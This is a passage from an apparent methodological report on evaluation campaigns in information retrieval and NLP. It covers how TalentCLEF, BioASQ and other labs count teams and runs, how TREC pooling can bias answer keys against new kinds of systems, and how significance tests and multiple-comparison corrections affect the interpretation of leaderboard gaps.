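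BioASQ, a CLEF lab on biomedical text, had the largest run total of these campaigns. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) reports 87 distinct teams and more than 1,000 runs over six tasks. The 87 includes only teams that took part. In a task on relations between medical terms, for example, 20 teams registered, but the total includes only the seven that submitted predictions. The comparable TalentCLEF figure is therefore its 29 submitting teams, not its 113 registered teams.

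The run totals are harder to compare because tasks count runs differently. BioASQ's question-answering task received 821 submissions from 45 teams and 151 distinct systems. The organisers released the questions in four batches and ran three phases on each, so one system could account for up to 12 submissions. BioASQ's summarisation task counted each language separately, and one team's 14 runs covered 14 languages. At TalentCLEF, a team puts its results for all languages into one file, which counts as one submission.

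Other CLEF labs use different rules. HIPE, the lab on historical texts, ranks runs individually, so one team can take the top two places, as happened in its German results. FinMMEval, the lab on financial language models, keeps only the latest entry from each email address for its English task, so a team that uploads ten times from one address would count as one entry.

Many more teams can register for a shared task than submit to it. At CHIP, a Chinese conference on health information processing, one task asked systems to find descriptions of symptoms in medical articles and link them to the right patient. *Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports 455 registered teams and 103 "valid submissions" on the final leaderboard. Teams could upload three runs a day in the final phase, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 103 are runs or teams.

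Forty-three teams reportedly beat the baseline, so between 43 and 103 teams must have reached the final phase, or 9% to 23% of those registered. The share was 26% at TalentCLEF in 2026 and 38% at StanceEval.

### Why organisers report such large numbers

CLEF's rules give organisers a reason to count generously. Organisers who want to run a lab again have to report its participants and runs, and CLEF's call for the 2026 labs did not define either term. The length of a lab's conference session also depended partly on its number of submissions. Reporting 113 teams and more than 400 submissions makes a stronger case than reporting 17 teams and perhaps 100 test runs.

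These rules don't prove that TalentCLEF's organisers chose their figures to impress CLEF, and both overviews give the smaller numbers further down. Convenience may explain the choice just as well, since registration figures come straight from the sign-up form and a competition website can count uploads automatically. Working out how many teams made a serious attempt takes more effort.

None of the overviews explains why most registered teams never submit, so any explanation is an inference. Registering takes little work, since CLEF's 2026 labs only required filling in one online form. Some people probably sign up to look at the data, to keep the option of taking part or to receive announcements. Access to the data is a weaker reason at TalentCLEF than at labs with restricted data, because TalentCLEF's organisers put the datasets on Zenodo, a public repository.

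TalentCLEF's figures are consistent with many teams registering before they are sure they will submit. In 2026, 79 teams registered for both tasks, but only seven submitted to both. Registration was due to close three days after the evaluation phase began, so a team could still sign up when it had barely started work. Others presumably ran out of time, or gave up after a poor score during development. Organisers already have registered teams' email addresses and could survey them to separate these causes.

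### What each count is evidence of

The number of registered teams is evidence of interest. If 113 teams register for a task on résumés and skills, many researchers have heard of the campaign and think the topic might be worth their time. The number is weak evidence of how good the winning system is, because teams that never submit don't make the competition harder.

The number of submitting teams is better evidence of competition than the number of registered teams. classum won the 2026 résumé task against at most 20 other teams, not 90 or 112, and the main table gives scores for ten of them. A first place is more impressive when more capable teams enter, but a student's first attempt and a company's main product each count as one team. The count is also a poor guide to the best possible performance, since strong groups may not have entered.

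Runs are evidence of effort, with the reservations above about who made them and where. The number of test runs also matters when interpreting scores, because a team with five attempts has five chances of a lucky result. Development runs show that teams were tuning their systems, which can improve performance generally or only on the development data.

The number of distinct systems is a better guide to the range of methods in a campaign than the number of runs, but two systems may differ only in a setting. In the 2025 job-title task, VerbaNexAI's best run had the same score as the organisers' baseline in all three languages and on the gender test, so the two probably used the same model. The 12 teams in the table may therefore represent only 11 approaches that differ from the baseline.

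Separate teams can also come from one institution, as a few did at TalentCLEF in 2025, and they often use similar methods. Nine of the 12 teams listed for the 2026 résumé task used reranking, in which a slower, more thorough model reorders the candidates found by a fast one. The popularity of reranking does not show that it works. The winner, classum, used it, but so did most of the weaker teams, and the overview lists no reranking for QTPride, which came second.

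System papers give the best evidence on methods, but they are the most selective source because they leave out teams that submitted runs but didn't write a paper. To judge whether a method works, researchers need to know about failed attempts.

In BioASQ's task on extracting information from papers about gut bacteria and the brain, for example, seventeen teams entered the part in which systems find names of things such as diseases and bacteria. The table in the overview includes only runs that beat the baseline, and these came from eight teams. Someone who saw only the table could think the baseline was easy to beat, but about half the teams failed to beat it.

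Printing only each team's best run also loses information. The best of several runs tends to overstate a team's performance, and the run chosen as best can change from one table to the next. In the 2026 résumé task, for example, the team VerbaNex has a different run in each of the three tables. Classum had both the highest MAP and the highest score on the gender test, but the identification numbers beside the scores belong to two different runs. The overview therefore does not establish that any single classum system was best on both measures, and an employer would need one system that did well on both.

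The full set of runs can show patterns that the best runs alone cannot. In 2025 the organisers plotted the scores of individual submissions against model size. One run per team would have given them few points to plot. Larger models did somewhat better on average in the job-title task, but the highest scores came from models with about 500 million parameters, which often outscored models with up to 7 billion. The plot cannot isolate the effect of size because the teams chose their own training methods.

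Many organisers publish the runs missing from their overviews elsewhere. TalentCLEF's *Task A Results* page has a table of the full results for the 2025 job-title task, and BioASQ's *Task 14b* pages list scores for individual systems in each batch. Readers of an overview need to know that these pages exist, since later papers are likely to cite the overview's shorter tables.

### A minimal reporting table

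Organisers could prevent most of this confusion with a small table for each task. The version below uses the 2026 TalentCLEF figures. Where the overview gives only a combined total, the table shows the range that the total and the run limits allow.

| Count | Résumé task | Skill task | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered teams | 91 | 101 | Interest |
| Teams with a development run | Not given | Not given | Serious attempts |
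| Development runs | 279 to 363 | 0 to 28 | Effort and tuning |
| Teams with a test run | 21 | 15 | Competition |
| Test runs | 21 to 105 | 15 to 43 | Number of chances at a high score |
| Median and highest number of test runs per team | Not given (limit 5) | Not given (limit 3) | How evenly teams shared the runs |
| Teams removed, with reasons | Not given | Not given | Rule-breaking and technical errors |
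| Teams with an official score | 11 | 9 | Size of the published comparison |
| Teams above the baseline | 11 of 11 | 9 of 9 | Difficulty for those ranked |
| Teams in the benchmark with a system paper | 12 | 9 | Documented methods |

A note under the table should define a run, because a campaign that counts each language or batch separately will report far more runs than one that doesn't. The note should also give the number of distinct systems, as BioASQ does for its question-answering task. In the baseline row, organisers should count every team that submitted, including those that wrote no paper.

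Organisers could report most of this with little effort. A competition website has to record which account made each upload to enforce a limit per team, so the numbers of development and test runs should already exist. StanceEval's overview comes closest to the full list and includes registrations, submitting teams for each track, reasons for removal, ranked teams and papers. Adding the number of runs per team would show readers how many attempts the top-ranked teams had made.

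## TREC: how submitted runs decide which documents are judged

At TREC, the submitted runs also determine which documents the assessors read. TREC-8, the 1999 campaign, used about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have taken about 26 million judgments. NIST's assessors made 86,830, all on documents that the runs had found. Teams that enter a TREC track therefore influence the judgments used to score their own runs and every later system tested on the same collection.

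### From runs to an answer key

*The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes how NIST pools documents for judging. Each team lists its runs in order of judging priority. NIST decides how many runs it can pool from each team and takes them in that order. For each topic, it combines the top-ranked documents from the selected runs, down to a fixed rank called the pool depth, and removes duplicates. An assessor, usually a retired intelligence analyst, then judges every document in the pool without knowing which system found it. NIST scores the runs as if every document outside the pool were not relevant.

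Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) report in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* that 41 teams submitted 129 runs to TREC-8, and that NIST pooled the top 100 documents for each topic from 71 of them. Each topic's pool would have held 7,100 documents if those runs had found entirely different ones, but they overlapped so much that the average was about 1,740. The other 58 runs added nothing to the pools, so their scores depended on documents that the pooled runs had also found.

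Treating unjudged documents as wrong can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents, X, Y and Z, but no pooled run ranked X high enough for an assessor to see it. A new system ranks X, Y and Z first, in that order. An older system, which contributed to the pool, ranks Y and Z first and never finds X.

| System | Average precision on the official key | Average precision on a complete key |
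|---|---|---|
| New system (X, Y, Z) | (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1.00 |
| Older system (Y, Z) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.00 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 |

The new system is better, but it scores well below the older one under the official key. It gets no credit for finding X, which also pushes Y and Z down a rank. The older system's score is inflated because the official key doesn't count X among the relevant documents it missed.

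One remedy is to delete unjudged documents from a ranking before scoring it. In the example, this would raise the new system's score to 1.00, which is correct. But if X were irrelevant, the correct score would be 0.58, and deleting X would wrongly raise it to 1.00. When a run contains many unjudged documents, neither deleting them nor counting them as irrelevant is safe, so researchers need to know how often those documents are relevant.

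### Removing a run's own contributions

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, tested this without new judgments. He took a run that had contributed to the pool, removed from the answer key every relevant document that only this run had found, and rescored the run on the reduced key. The drop in its score estimates how much the run would have lost if its team had not taken part, and therefore how much a later system might lose.

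A run's own contributions to the pool raised its score only slightly, by an average of 0.5% and at most 3.5% in the TREC-5 collection, and by an average of 2.2% in the older TREC-3 collection. Zobel also found that the pools had missed many relevant documents, so systems appeared to find a larger share of the relevant documents than they did. But the missing documents affected all the runs about equally, so comparisons between systems remained reliable.

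NIST later made the test stricter. Runs from one team often resemble each other, so when one run is removed, the team's other runs keep most of its documents in the key. The stricter version removes every document that only one team found. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) lists the results for several collections, including average differences of 0.8% for the main TREC-8 collection and 1.1% for the TREC-9 web collection. Scores change by about as much when a different assessor makes the judgments.

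The cross-language collections did much worse, with averages of 6.3% at TREC-8 and 8.0% in 2001. Buckley and colleagues attribute this to low participation in some languages. When only a few teams search the documents in a language, each team finds relevant documents that the others miss. A later team will probably also find new ones, and get no credit for them.

Buckley and colleagues point out that the test can fail to detect bias when all the runs come from similar systems. Such runs find and miss the same documents, so removing one team changes almost nothing, and the collection passes even if it would be unfair to a different kind of system.

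### The run that exposed a biased pool

The clearest case of such a bias came from TREC 2005. Two tracks shared AQUAINT, a new collection of about a million news stories, and reused 50 topics that NIST had already run on an older collection half that size. The 50 pooled runs used many different methods, and some involved human searchers, so NIST had good reason to expect a sound answer key. But this variety also made the pool large, and the budget covered only the top 55 documents from each run instead of the usual 100.

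Chris Buckley's company, Sabir Research, entered a run that used the older judgments. For each topic, it searched the new collection with the 250 terms that occurred most often in the old collection's relevant documents. The run put 2,750 documents into the pool, of which 405 were relevant documents that no other run had contributed, the highest proportion in the history of TREC's main collections. Its MAP was middling, at 0.266, and would have been 0.202 without those 405 documents, a loss of 23%. When the other runs were tested the same way, one lost 12% and the rest lost 8% or less.

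Buckley and colleagues traced the difference to the words in the topics' titles. Most search systems rank documents that contain the title words near the top. In a small collection these documents run out, so a pool 100 deep also includes relevant documents that use other words. A large collection has enough documents with the title words to fill the pool.

To check this, the researchers measured the share of documents marked relevant by assessors that contained an average title word. It was 59% for the old collection and 72% for AQUAINT, and it was higher for AQUAINT on 48 of the 50 topics. Among the relevant documents that only the Sabir run found, it was 53%. AQUAINT evidently did contain relevant documents with few title words, but 49 other runs had not brought them into the pool.

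The problem is probably worse in TREC's 2004 and 2005 collections of 25 million web pages, where an average title word appeared in about 89% and 90% of the known relevant documents, respectively. The 2005 collection still did fairly well when NIST removed each team in turn, with an average loss of 3.9%. Nearly all its runs had started from the title words, so no run differed enough to reveal what the others had missed. Buckley and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the evidence of bias in these collections is circumstantial.

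Researchers can still use a biased collection, because unjudged relevant documents mostly lower a new system's score. A new system that outscores the pooled runs is therefore probably better than they are. A low score is harder to interpret, since the system may have found relevant documents that no assessor read. Comparisons among the pooled runs should be unaffected.

### Neural systems on a collection from 1999

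The bias towards title words became more worrying once search systems began to use neural networks, which can match a document to a query even when they share few words. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020), Yilmaz and colleagues warned that collections built only from the results of traditional systems might be unfair to neural ones. Most existing collections predated neural retrieval.

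Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25, a standard method that scores documents by the query words they contain. They pooled these five runs to a depth of 50, together with 52 of the old runs that NIST had not pooled in 1999. New assessors, who could consult the original judgments, then judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents.

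Only 158 of them, or 4%, were relevant. Two of the neural runs found 23 each, the most of any run, which is fewer than one for every two topics. The researchers then ranked all 134 runs, old and new, by MAP, once using the original key and once using the enlarged one.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of runs change order. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The result was 0.9933, which means about 30 of the 8,911 pairs changed order. Rankings on single topics were less stable. On one topic, a neural run rose 53 places, although its average precision only went from 0.002 to 0.019.

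The collection's strength came largely from the 13 manual TREC-8 runs, in which a person had helped, for example by rewriting queries or reading documents and searching again. Of the 4,728 relevant documents in the original key, 1,131 had come only from manual runs. When Voorhees and colleagues removed these documents and rebuilt the pools with the remaining automatic runs and runs from the three 2021 neural systems, the new pools recovered fewer than 100 of them.

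The neural runs were also weak. They came from models trained on other data, and the researchers submitted their first attempts without tuning. One ranked 96th of the 134 runs, below plain BM25. Stronger systems might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues reply that a system's score would be seriously wrong only if it found many such documents and ranked them above most of the known relevant ones. This is a good argument for TREC-8, which had deep pools and topics with limited numbers of relevant documents, but the experiment does not cover the much stronger language models released since.

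The result does not refute the warning from Yilmaz and colleagues, which was about shallow pools. A pool 100 documents deep that includes results from skilled human searchers can allow a fair evaluation of a new kind of system when a pool 10 deep might not. Few organisers have the resources to repeat the TREC-8 approach, and Voorhees and colleagues concede that it is not very practical advice for larger collections.

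### Topics with too many relevant documents

TREC's Deep Learning track, which began in 2019, used data from MS MARCO, a large set of questions from the Bing search engine. Assessors first judged pools only 10 documents deep. Software then used their judgments to find other documents likely to be relevant, and the assessors judged those too, until new relevant documents became rare or the money ran out. This method worked in 2019 and 2020.

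In 2021 the organisers moved to a new collection with nearly four times as many documents. *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, Voorhees's slides on language evaluation, shows how the method broke down. The assessors made 13,058 judgments in the main phase. For 40 of the 57 topics, more than half of the documents they judged were relevant. At TREC-8, about 5% of judged documents were relevant. *TREC-COVID* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that if more than a third of the judged documents are relevant, many relevant documents very likely remain unfound.

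Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) conclude in *Too many Relevants* that researchers cannot reliably reuse the 2021 collection. Nobody knew the total number of relevant documents, so average precision and other measures that depend on it were unreliable even for the runs that had built the pools. Measures that use only the top of the list also failed. When a topic has several hundred relevant documents, almost any competent system can fill its top ten with them, and the scores no longer separate a good system from a very good one. The usual checks on a collection, such as removing one team at a time, fail too because they rely on the same scores.

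*Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers changed the design for 2022. Assessors judged only passages, and each document received the highest judgment given to any of its passages. When several passages were nearly identical, the assessors judged one and the rest received the same label. An assessor dropped a topic after the first 100 passages if at least half were relevant or none was. To enter the final set, a topic needed at least 150 judged passages and at least four relevant ones, with less than 40% relevant overall.

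Of the 229 candidate topics, 76 passed. Craswell and colleagues were more confident that others could reuse this collection, and its scores separated systems better. But the rules favour questions with few good answers. Someone searching for general advice on a common subject may have hundreds of good passages to choose from, and the 2022 test gives little evidence of how well a system serves that person.

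Repeated use may also make a collection a less reliable test. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) hypothesizes that researchers who keep improving models against one fixed set of judgments end up fitting them to the assessors' opinions. Its main example is the 2019 Deep Learning collection, which received 32 citations at two conferences in 2024. This problem would affect even a collection with complete judgments.

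### Why the variety of methods matters most

A run improves the answer key only if it brings in relevant documents that other runs miss. The single Sabir run did so in 2005, as did the manual runs at TREC-8. By contrast, ten runs of one system with slightly different settings may return nearly the same documents, and the pool hardly grows. The Deep Learning track's figures show why organisers should watch this:

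| Year | Groups | Runs | Runs that used a pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 15 | 75 | 44% |
| 2020 | 25 | 123 | 57% |
| 2021 | 19 | 129 | 76% |
| 2022 | 14 | 142 | 85% |

The number of runs almost doubled in three years, but the 2022 runs came from fewer groups than in any earlier year, and most used the same kind of technology. Of the 142 runs, 59 were extra baselines that the organisers had asked teams to submit to enrich the pools. Craswell and colleagues leave open whether the convergence on one kind of technology is healthy or premature. It is a risk for the answer key, because a future system that works differently may find relevant passages that none of these runs ranked highly.

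However, varied runs cost more to judge, because each unusual run adds new documents for assessors to read. On a fixed budget, the organisers have to make the pool shallower, as NIST did in 2005. TREC-COVID, a 2020 campaign on searching coronavirus research, had budgeted for an average of 200 documents per topic, but the number and diversity of the runs made it hard to stay within that. The organisers collected about 69,000 judgments over several rounds. Voorhees calls the resulting collection excellent, but for some topics the assessors had judged almost 1% of all the documents, which she describes as an enormous share.

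Limits on runs per team therefore protect the collection as well as the ranking. If NIST pooled every run, a team with forty similar runs would take up much of the assessors' time. In 2022 the Deep Learning track allowed each team three official runs and five baselines per task. It pooled all the baselines, plus each team's three preferred runs for each of the two ways of entering the passage task.

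Methods that get more out of the judging budget can remove this protection. One such method, which the TREC Common Core track used in 2017, keeps picking documents from whichever runs have produced the most relevant ones so far. In an example from Voorhees, 98 of one run's first 100 documents for a topic were relevant, and that run alone supplied a third of the relevant documents the method selected, to the exclusion of others. In a test with an average of 300 judgments per topic, one run ranked 11 places lower on precision in the top ten than it did under the full judgments.

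TalentCLEF's résumé task avoids the problem because its set of documents is small and fixed. Judging all 476 résumés for each of the 40 job descriptions takes 19,040 judgments per language, less than a quarter of the TREC-8 total. Experts made all of these judgments, so a new system cannot return an unjudged résumé, and the answer key would be just as complete if only two teams had entered. But the small set also makes the task much easier than searching a million documents.

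Even there, the skill task has become too large for this approach. Its 125 job titles and 5,358 skills make 669,750 pairs, nearly eight times the number of judgments at TREC-8. The organisers extended the key partly by automatic methods, and a correct skill that these methods missed would lower a system's score, as an unjudged document does at TREC.

### Participation in TREC 2025

Soboroff and Awad report that 73 groups from 23 countries took part in TREC 2025. The number of groups has fluctuated over the years, peaking at 121 in 2011 and falling to 46 in 2023.

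The list of participants is less varied than its 73 entries suggest. Seven belong to one research centre at Johns Hopkins University, and four of those have names that differ only in the method, such as reranking or retrieval. Several other institutions appear two or three times. As at TalentCLEF, separate teams from one institution may be using similar methods.

The groups were also unevenly spread over the ten tracks. The two largest tracks had 23 and 20 groups, and both were on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer from them. The other eight had between four and ten groups each. The run counts for all ten tracks add up to 598, of which the two largest tracks account for 270.

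Product Search, the smallest track, received 26 runs from four groups. Its pools probably lack relevant products that a fifth group with a different method would have found, so researchers who test a new product search system on this collection should check how many of the system's top results are unjudged. A track with 20 groups is less likely to miss relevant documents, provided that the groups do not all use the same few language models.

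In the generation tracks, having many participating teams does not make the judgments reusable. A retrieved document is the same in every run, so its judgment applies to any later system that returns it. But two systems rarely write the same answer, and a judgment of one answer cannot simply be transferred to another. Soboroff and Awad therefore say that the current methods for judging generated answers do not produce reusable test collections. A team that missed the 2025 campaign can still score its retrieval on the judged documents, but its written answers would need new judgments.

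## TREC's archived runs: when a difference in scores can be trusted

Even with complete judgments, the systems in a TREC results table might rank differently on other queries. A system can do well on one query and badly on another, and a campaign uses only a sample of queries, often 50. Because TREC archives its runs, researchers can rescore them on different sets of queries and count how often two systems change places.

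### Testing the same runs on different queries

In his 1998 study of pooling, Zobel split the TREC-5 queries into two equal sets, compared about 4,500 pairs of runs on each, and tested the differences for statistical significance. A difference is usually called statistically significant if a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time between two equally good systems. Zobel found only seven pairs in which one run was significantly better on one set of queries but no better on the other.

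In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) estimated how likely a new set of queries is to reverse the order of two runs, given the gap in their average scores and the number of queries. They randomly split the queries of several TREC collections into two sets, 50 times. They left out the weakest quarter of the runs because including them would have made the comparisons look more reliable than they are. They then compared each remaining pair of runs on both sets and counted an error whenever the pair changed order. Grouping the errors by number of queries and size of gap gave the probabilities.

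These probabilities were higher than Voorhees and Buckley had expected. With 50 queries, the risk of a reversal fell to 5% only when two systems' MAP scores differed by about 0.05 to 0.06. Karen Spärck Jones had suggested a similar rule of thumb in 1974, that a gap above 0.05 was noticeable and one above 0.10 material. Many teams ranked next to each other in results tables differ by much less than 0.05.

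Voorhees and Buckley extrapolated the figure for 50 queries from the errors they measured on sets of up to 25, because a collection of 50 queries can't be split into two separate sets larger than that. Sanderson and Zobel (2005), in *Information retrieval system evaluation*, noted that drawing half of the queries fixes the other half, and that this dependence might exaggerate the disagreement between the two. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, tested this by also drawing the sets with replacement, so that the same query could appear more than once. The two methods gave almost the same rates of disagreement.

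A fixed threshold also ignores how consistent a difference is. An average lead of 0.035 will probably hold on new queries if one system beats the other by that much on nearly every query, but it may well not if it comes from three large wins and many small losses. With 50 queries, a gap of 0.035 is significant only if the standard deviation of the per-query differences is below about 0.12. *Design of information retrieval experiments* reports that 0.035 was enough on average at 50 queries when researchers used a significance test, but that individual pairs of systems needed anywhere from 10 to 722 queries.

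### How many queries are enough

Advice on how many queries to use has varied widely, as the short history in *A few good topics* shows. In 1976 Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen considered fewer than 75 queries of little use and 250 usually acceptable. In 2000 Buckley and Voorhees recommended at least 25 and thought 50 better, and in 2008 Webber, Moffat and Zobel arrived at 150. Roitero and colleagues (2020) cite a later estimate of about 200 for reasonable statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size.

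These numbers differ partly because they apply to different comparisons. Twenty-five queries may be enough to separate a good system from a poor one, but not to separate two good ones. The standard error of an average, which measures how much the average typically varies from sample to sample, shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Organisers therefore need four times as many queries to detect a gap half as large.

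Roitero and colleagues also find that a small, well-chosen subset of queries can rank runs about as well as the full set. Organisers of a new campaign would find this hard to use, because they have to choose the queries before they see how any run performs on them.

### Many runs and many comparisons

A significance test at the 5% level limits the risk of a false positive for one comparison, but six systems make 15 pairs. If all six are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one pair looks significantly different is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. Tests that share a system are not independent, so the true figure differs somewhat, but the risk still grows quickly with the number of systems.

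Carterette (2012), in *Multiple testing in statistical analysis of systems-based information retrieval experiments*, addressed this problem with a test called the randomised Tukey HSD. The test assumes that all the systems are equally good, so it makes no difference which system got which score. For each query, a program shuffles the scores among the systems. It then averages each system's shuffled scores over all the queries and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. Repeating this many thousands of times shows how large the widest gap tends to be by chance. Two systems count as different only if the gap between their actual averages is larger than nearly all the recorded gaps.

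Other corrections work on the p-values of ordinary pairwise tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two systems are equally good. Suppose a researcher tests a new system against five baselines and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.045 and 0.200. The number of significant results depends on the correction:

| Correction | Thresholds, from smallest p-value to largest | Significant results |
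|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 for all | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040, 0.050 | 3 |
| Holm | 0.010, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.050 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 0.010 for all | 1 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 0.0044, 0.0088, 0.0131, 0.0175, 0.0219 | 1 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method does the same for the smallest p-value, then relaxes the threshold for each larger one and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both limit the chance of making even one false claim. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false claims among the significant results. Benjamini-Yekutieli is a stricter version that also allows for dependence between the tests.

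Many researchers apply none of these. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False* (2025), a blog post about the field's main conference, reports that about half of the papers in one session had not corrected for multiple tests. One session is weak evidence about a whole field, but it fits Ferro and Sanderson's concern about common practice.

### What critics of the corrections object to

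The main objection is that corrections hide real differences. In a 2013 experiment on a collection with tens of thousands of queries, corrected tests missed many real differences when run on samples of 50 queries. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) examined this objection in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, using simulated systems so that they knew which differences were real. From each of the 129 TREC-8 runs, they estimated how likely a document at each rank was to be relevant, and used these probabilities to generate new rankings. Rankings generated from the same probabilities represent equally good systems, so any significant difference between them is an error. To create systems that really differed, they altered the probabilities.

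Uncorrected tests made far too many errors. Only the randomised Tukey test matched the intended 5% error rate throughout, but with five or ten systems it had almost no chance of detecting all the real differences. Otero and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which came close to the intended error rate at 50 queries and detected more real differences than any other corrected test.

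There are two reasons for caution about this recommendation. First, when researchers checked the tests on real runs from TREC's 2009 Million Query track, they treated any MAP gap above 0.0005 as a real difference. This covered 590 of the 595 pairs of runs, so missing a gap was counted as an error even when no searcher would notice it. Second, the Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the per-query differences, while papers usually report the difference in averages. A system that improves many queries slightly and makes a few much worse can pass the test without raising MAP.

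Ferro and Sanderson make the strongest case for correction. They counted the pairs of runs that differed significantly in TREC's 2004 Robust track, which had 249 queries and 110 runs. The table gives the average number of significant pairs, out of 5,995, over 1,000 random draws of each size. The uncorrected and Bonferroni columns use a t-test, the most common test for comparing two averages.

| Queries | No correction | Tukey HSD | Bonferroni |
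|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,254 | 327 | Fewer than 1 |
| 25 | 3,361 | 1,432 | 889 |
| 50 | 4,042 | 2,104 | 1,869 |
| 125 | 4,721 | 3,134 | 3,159 |

From this and two later collections, they conclude that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significant results are probably false positives. Their own counts suggest that this is too high. Even if the two runs in each of the 5,995 pairs were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would mark only about 300 pairs as different. At 25 queries the uncorrected test marked 3,361, so no more than about 9% of those should be false. Most of the results that the corrections removed were probably real differences that 25 queries were too few to establish under a stricter threshold. The 125-query results support this, since the corrected tests found more than twice as many differences with the larger set.

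False positives are a larger problem when a team compares its own runs, because their scores are usually close. Ferro and Sanderson counted 435 such pairs in the 2004 track, and with 25 queries about 143 of them were significantly different on the uncorrected test. Chance could account for 22 of these, or 15%. They also found that significant differences between runs from one team were less likely to recur on a second set of queries than those between runs from the whole track. Voorhees and Buckley found the opposite in 2002, when they compared how often pairs changed order. Published papers may contain a higher share of false positives than either analysis shows, since researchers tend to publish the variants that worked.

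Corrections also depend on which comparisons the researcher counts. RMIT University submitted five runs to TREC's 2018 Common Core track, which makes ten pairs and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005. Counting all 72 runs in the track gives 2,556 pairs and lowers the threshold to 0.00002. The same two RMIT runs can therefore differ significantly in the team's paper but not in an analysis of the whole track. A researcher should decide which comparisons matter before seeing the scores, and report how many there were.

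A difference that is significant after correction may still not recur on other queries. RMIT's best run had an NDCG of 0.7190, against 0.6525 for its third-best, and the gap was significant on all 50 queries after a Tukey correction. Ferro and Sanderson then split the queries at random into two sets of 25. In 76% of the splits, the gap was significant on only one set, and it was almost never significant on both. Smaller sets make real differences harder to detect, so this does not prove that the gap was due to chance, but it does show that a gap of 0.07 can be only narrowly significant in a test of this size.

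### How much a team gains by reporting its best run

Multiple comparisons also affect a single team's score. When a team submits several runs and the results table shows only the best, that run may have scored highest partly by luck.

Suppose a run's average precision varies between queries with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the 40 test queries are a random sample of the queries the system might receive. The standard error of the run's MAP is then 0.2 / √40 = 0.032. Suppose also that a team submits five equally good runs whose errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of the five errors is on average 1.163 standard errors above zero, so the highest of the five scores will on average be 1.163 × 0.032 = 0.037 above the runs' true MAP.

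Independent errors are unrealistic here, because all five runs answer the same queries and usually share most of their components. If their errors correlate at 0.9, each error has a part that all the runs share, with 90% of the variance, and a part of its own with the remaining 10%. The shared part moves all five scores together and cannot affect which one is highest. The standard deviation of each run's own part is 0.032 × √0.1 = 0.010, so the expected gain is 1.163 × 0.010 = 0.012. For other numbers of runs, the same calculation gives:

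| Equally good runs | Expected gain, independent errors | Expected gain, errors correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.015 |

The gain from picking a team's best-scoring run grows with the number of runs, though more and more slowly, so private testing of many model variants can distort a leaderboard. The gain is smaller if one run is clearly better than the others, because that run would usually score highest anyway. A team that names its main run before seeing test scores gains nothing. If every team submits five similar runs, all the scores rise by about the same amount and the ranking changes little. The ranking is least fair when a team with five attempts narrowly beats a team with one.

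### The gaps in TalentCLEF's résumé task

In TalentCLEF's 2026 résumé task, classum came first with a MAP of 0.7140, 0.051 above QTPride's 0.6632. QTPride, bipboopbipboop (0.6532) and Skillberg.app (0.6496) took second to fourth place, within 0.014 of each other. The overview by Gasco and colleagues gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. Such figures would belong in the separate task overviews, to which it refers readers for details of the data, annotation and evaluation settings.

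Without archived runs, a reader comparing two teams has to assume how much each team's scores vary across queries and how strongly the two sets of scores correlate, that is, whether the same vacancies are hard for both. If each team's average precision has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the correlation is r, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2(1 − r)) per query. Dividing by √40 gives the standard error of the lead. The sample size is 40, not 80, because the Spanish vacancies are translations of the English ones.

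| Correlation between two teams | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for classum's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.032 | −0.013 to 0.115 |
| 0.7 | 0.024 | 0.001 to 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.022 to 0.079 |

classum's lead is significant on its own if the correlation is above roughly 0.7. After a Bonferroni correction for all 55 pairs among the 11 ranked teams, the correlation would have to be about 0.9. Voorhees and Buckley's threshold of 0.05 to 0.06 for 50 queries also makes this a borderline case, although it comes from TREC collections on which systems usually had much lower MAPs.

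The best-of-five effect could shrink the lead further. If classum submitted the maximum of five test runs and QTPride only one, luck could account for about 0.012 of the lead at the higher correlation between runs, leaving 0.039. If the runs' errors were independent, only 0.014 would remain. The overview does not give the number of runs per team.

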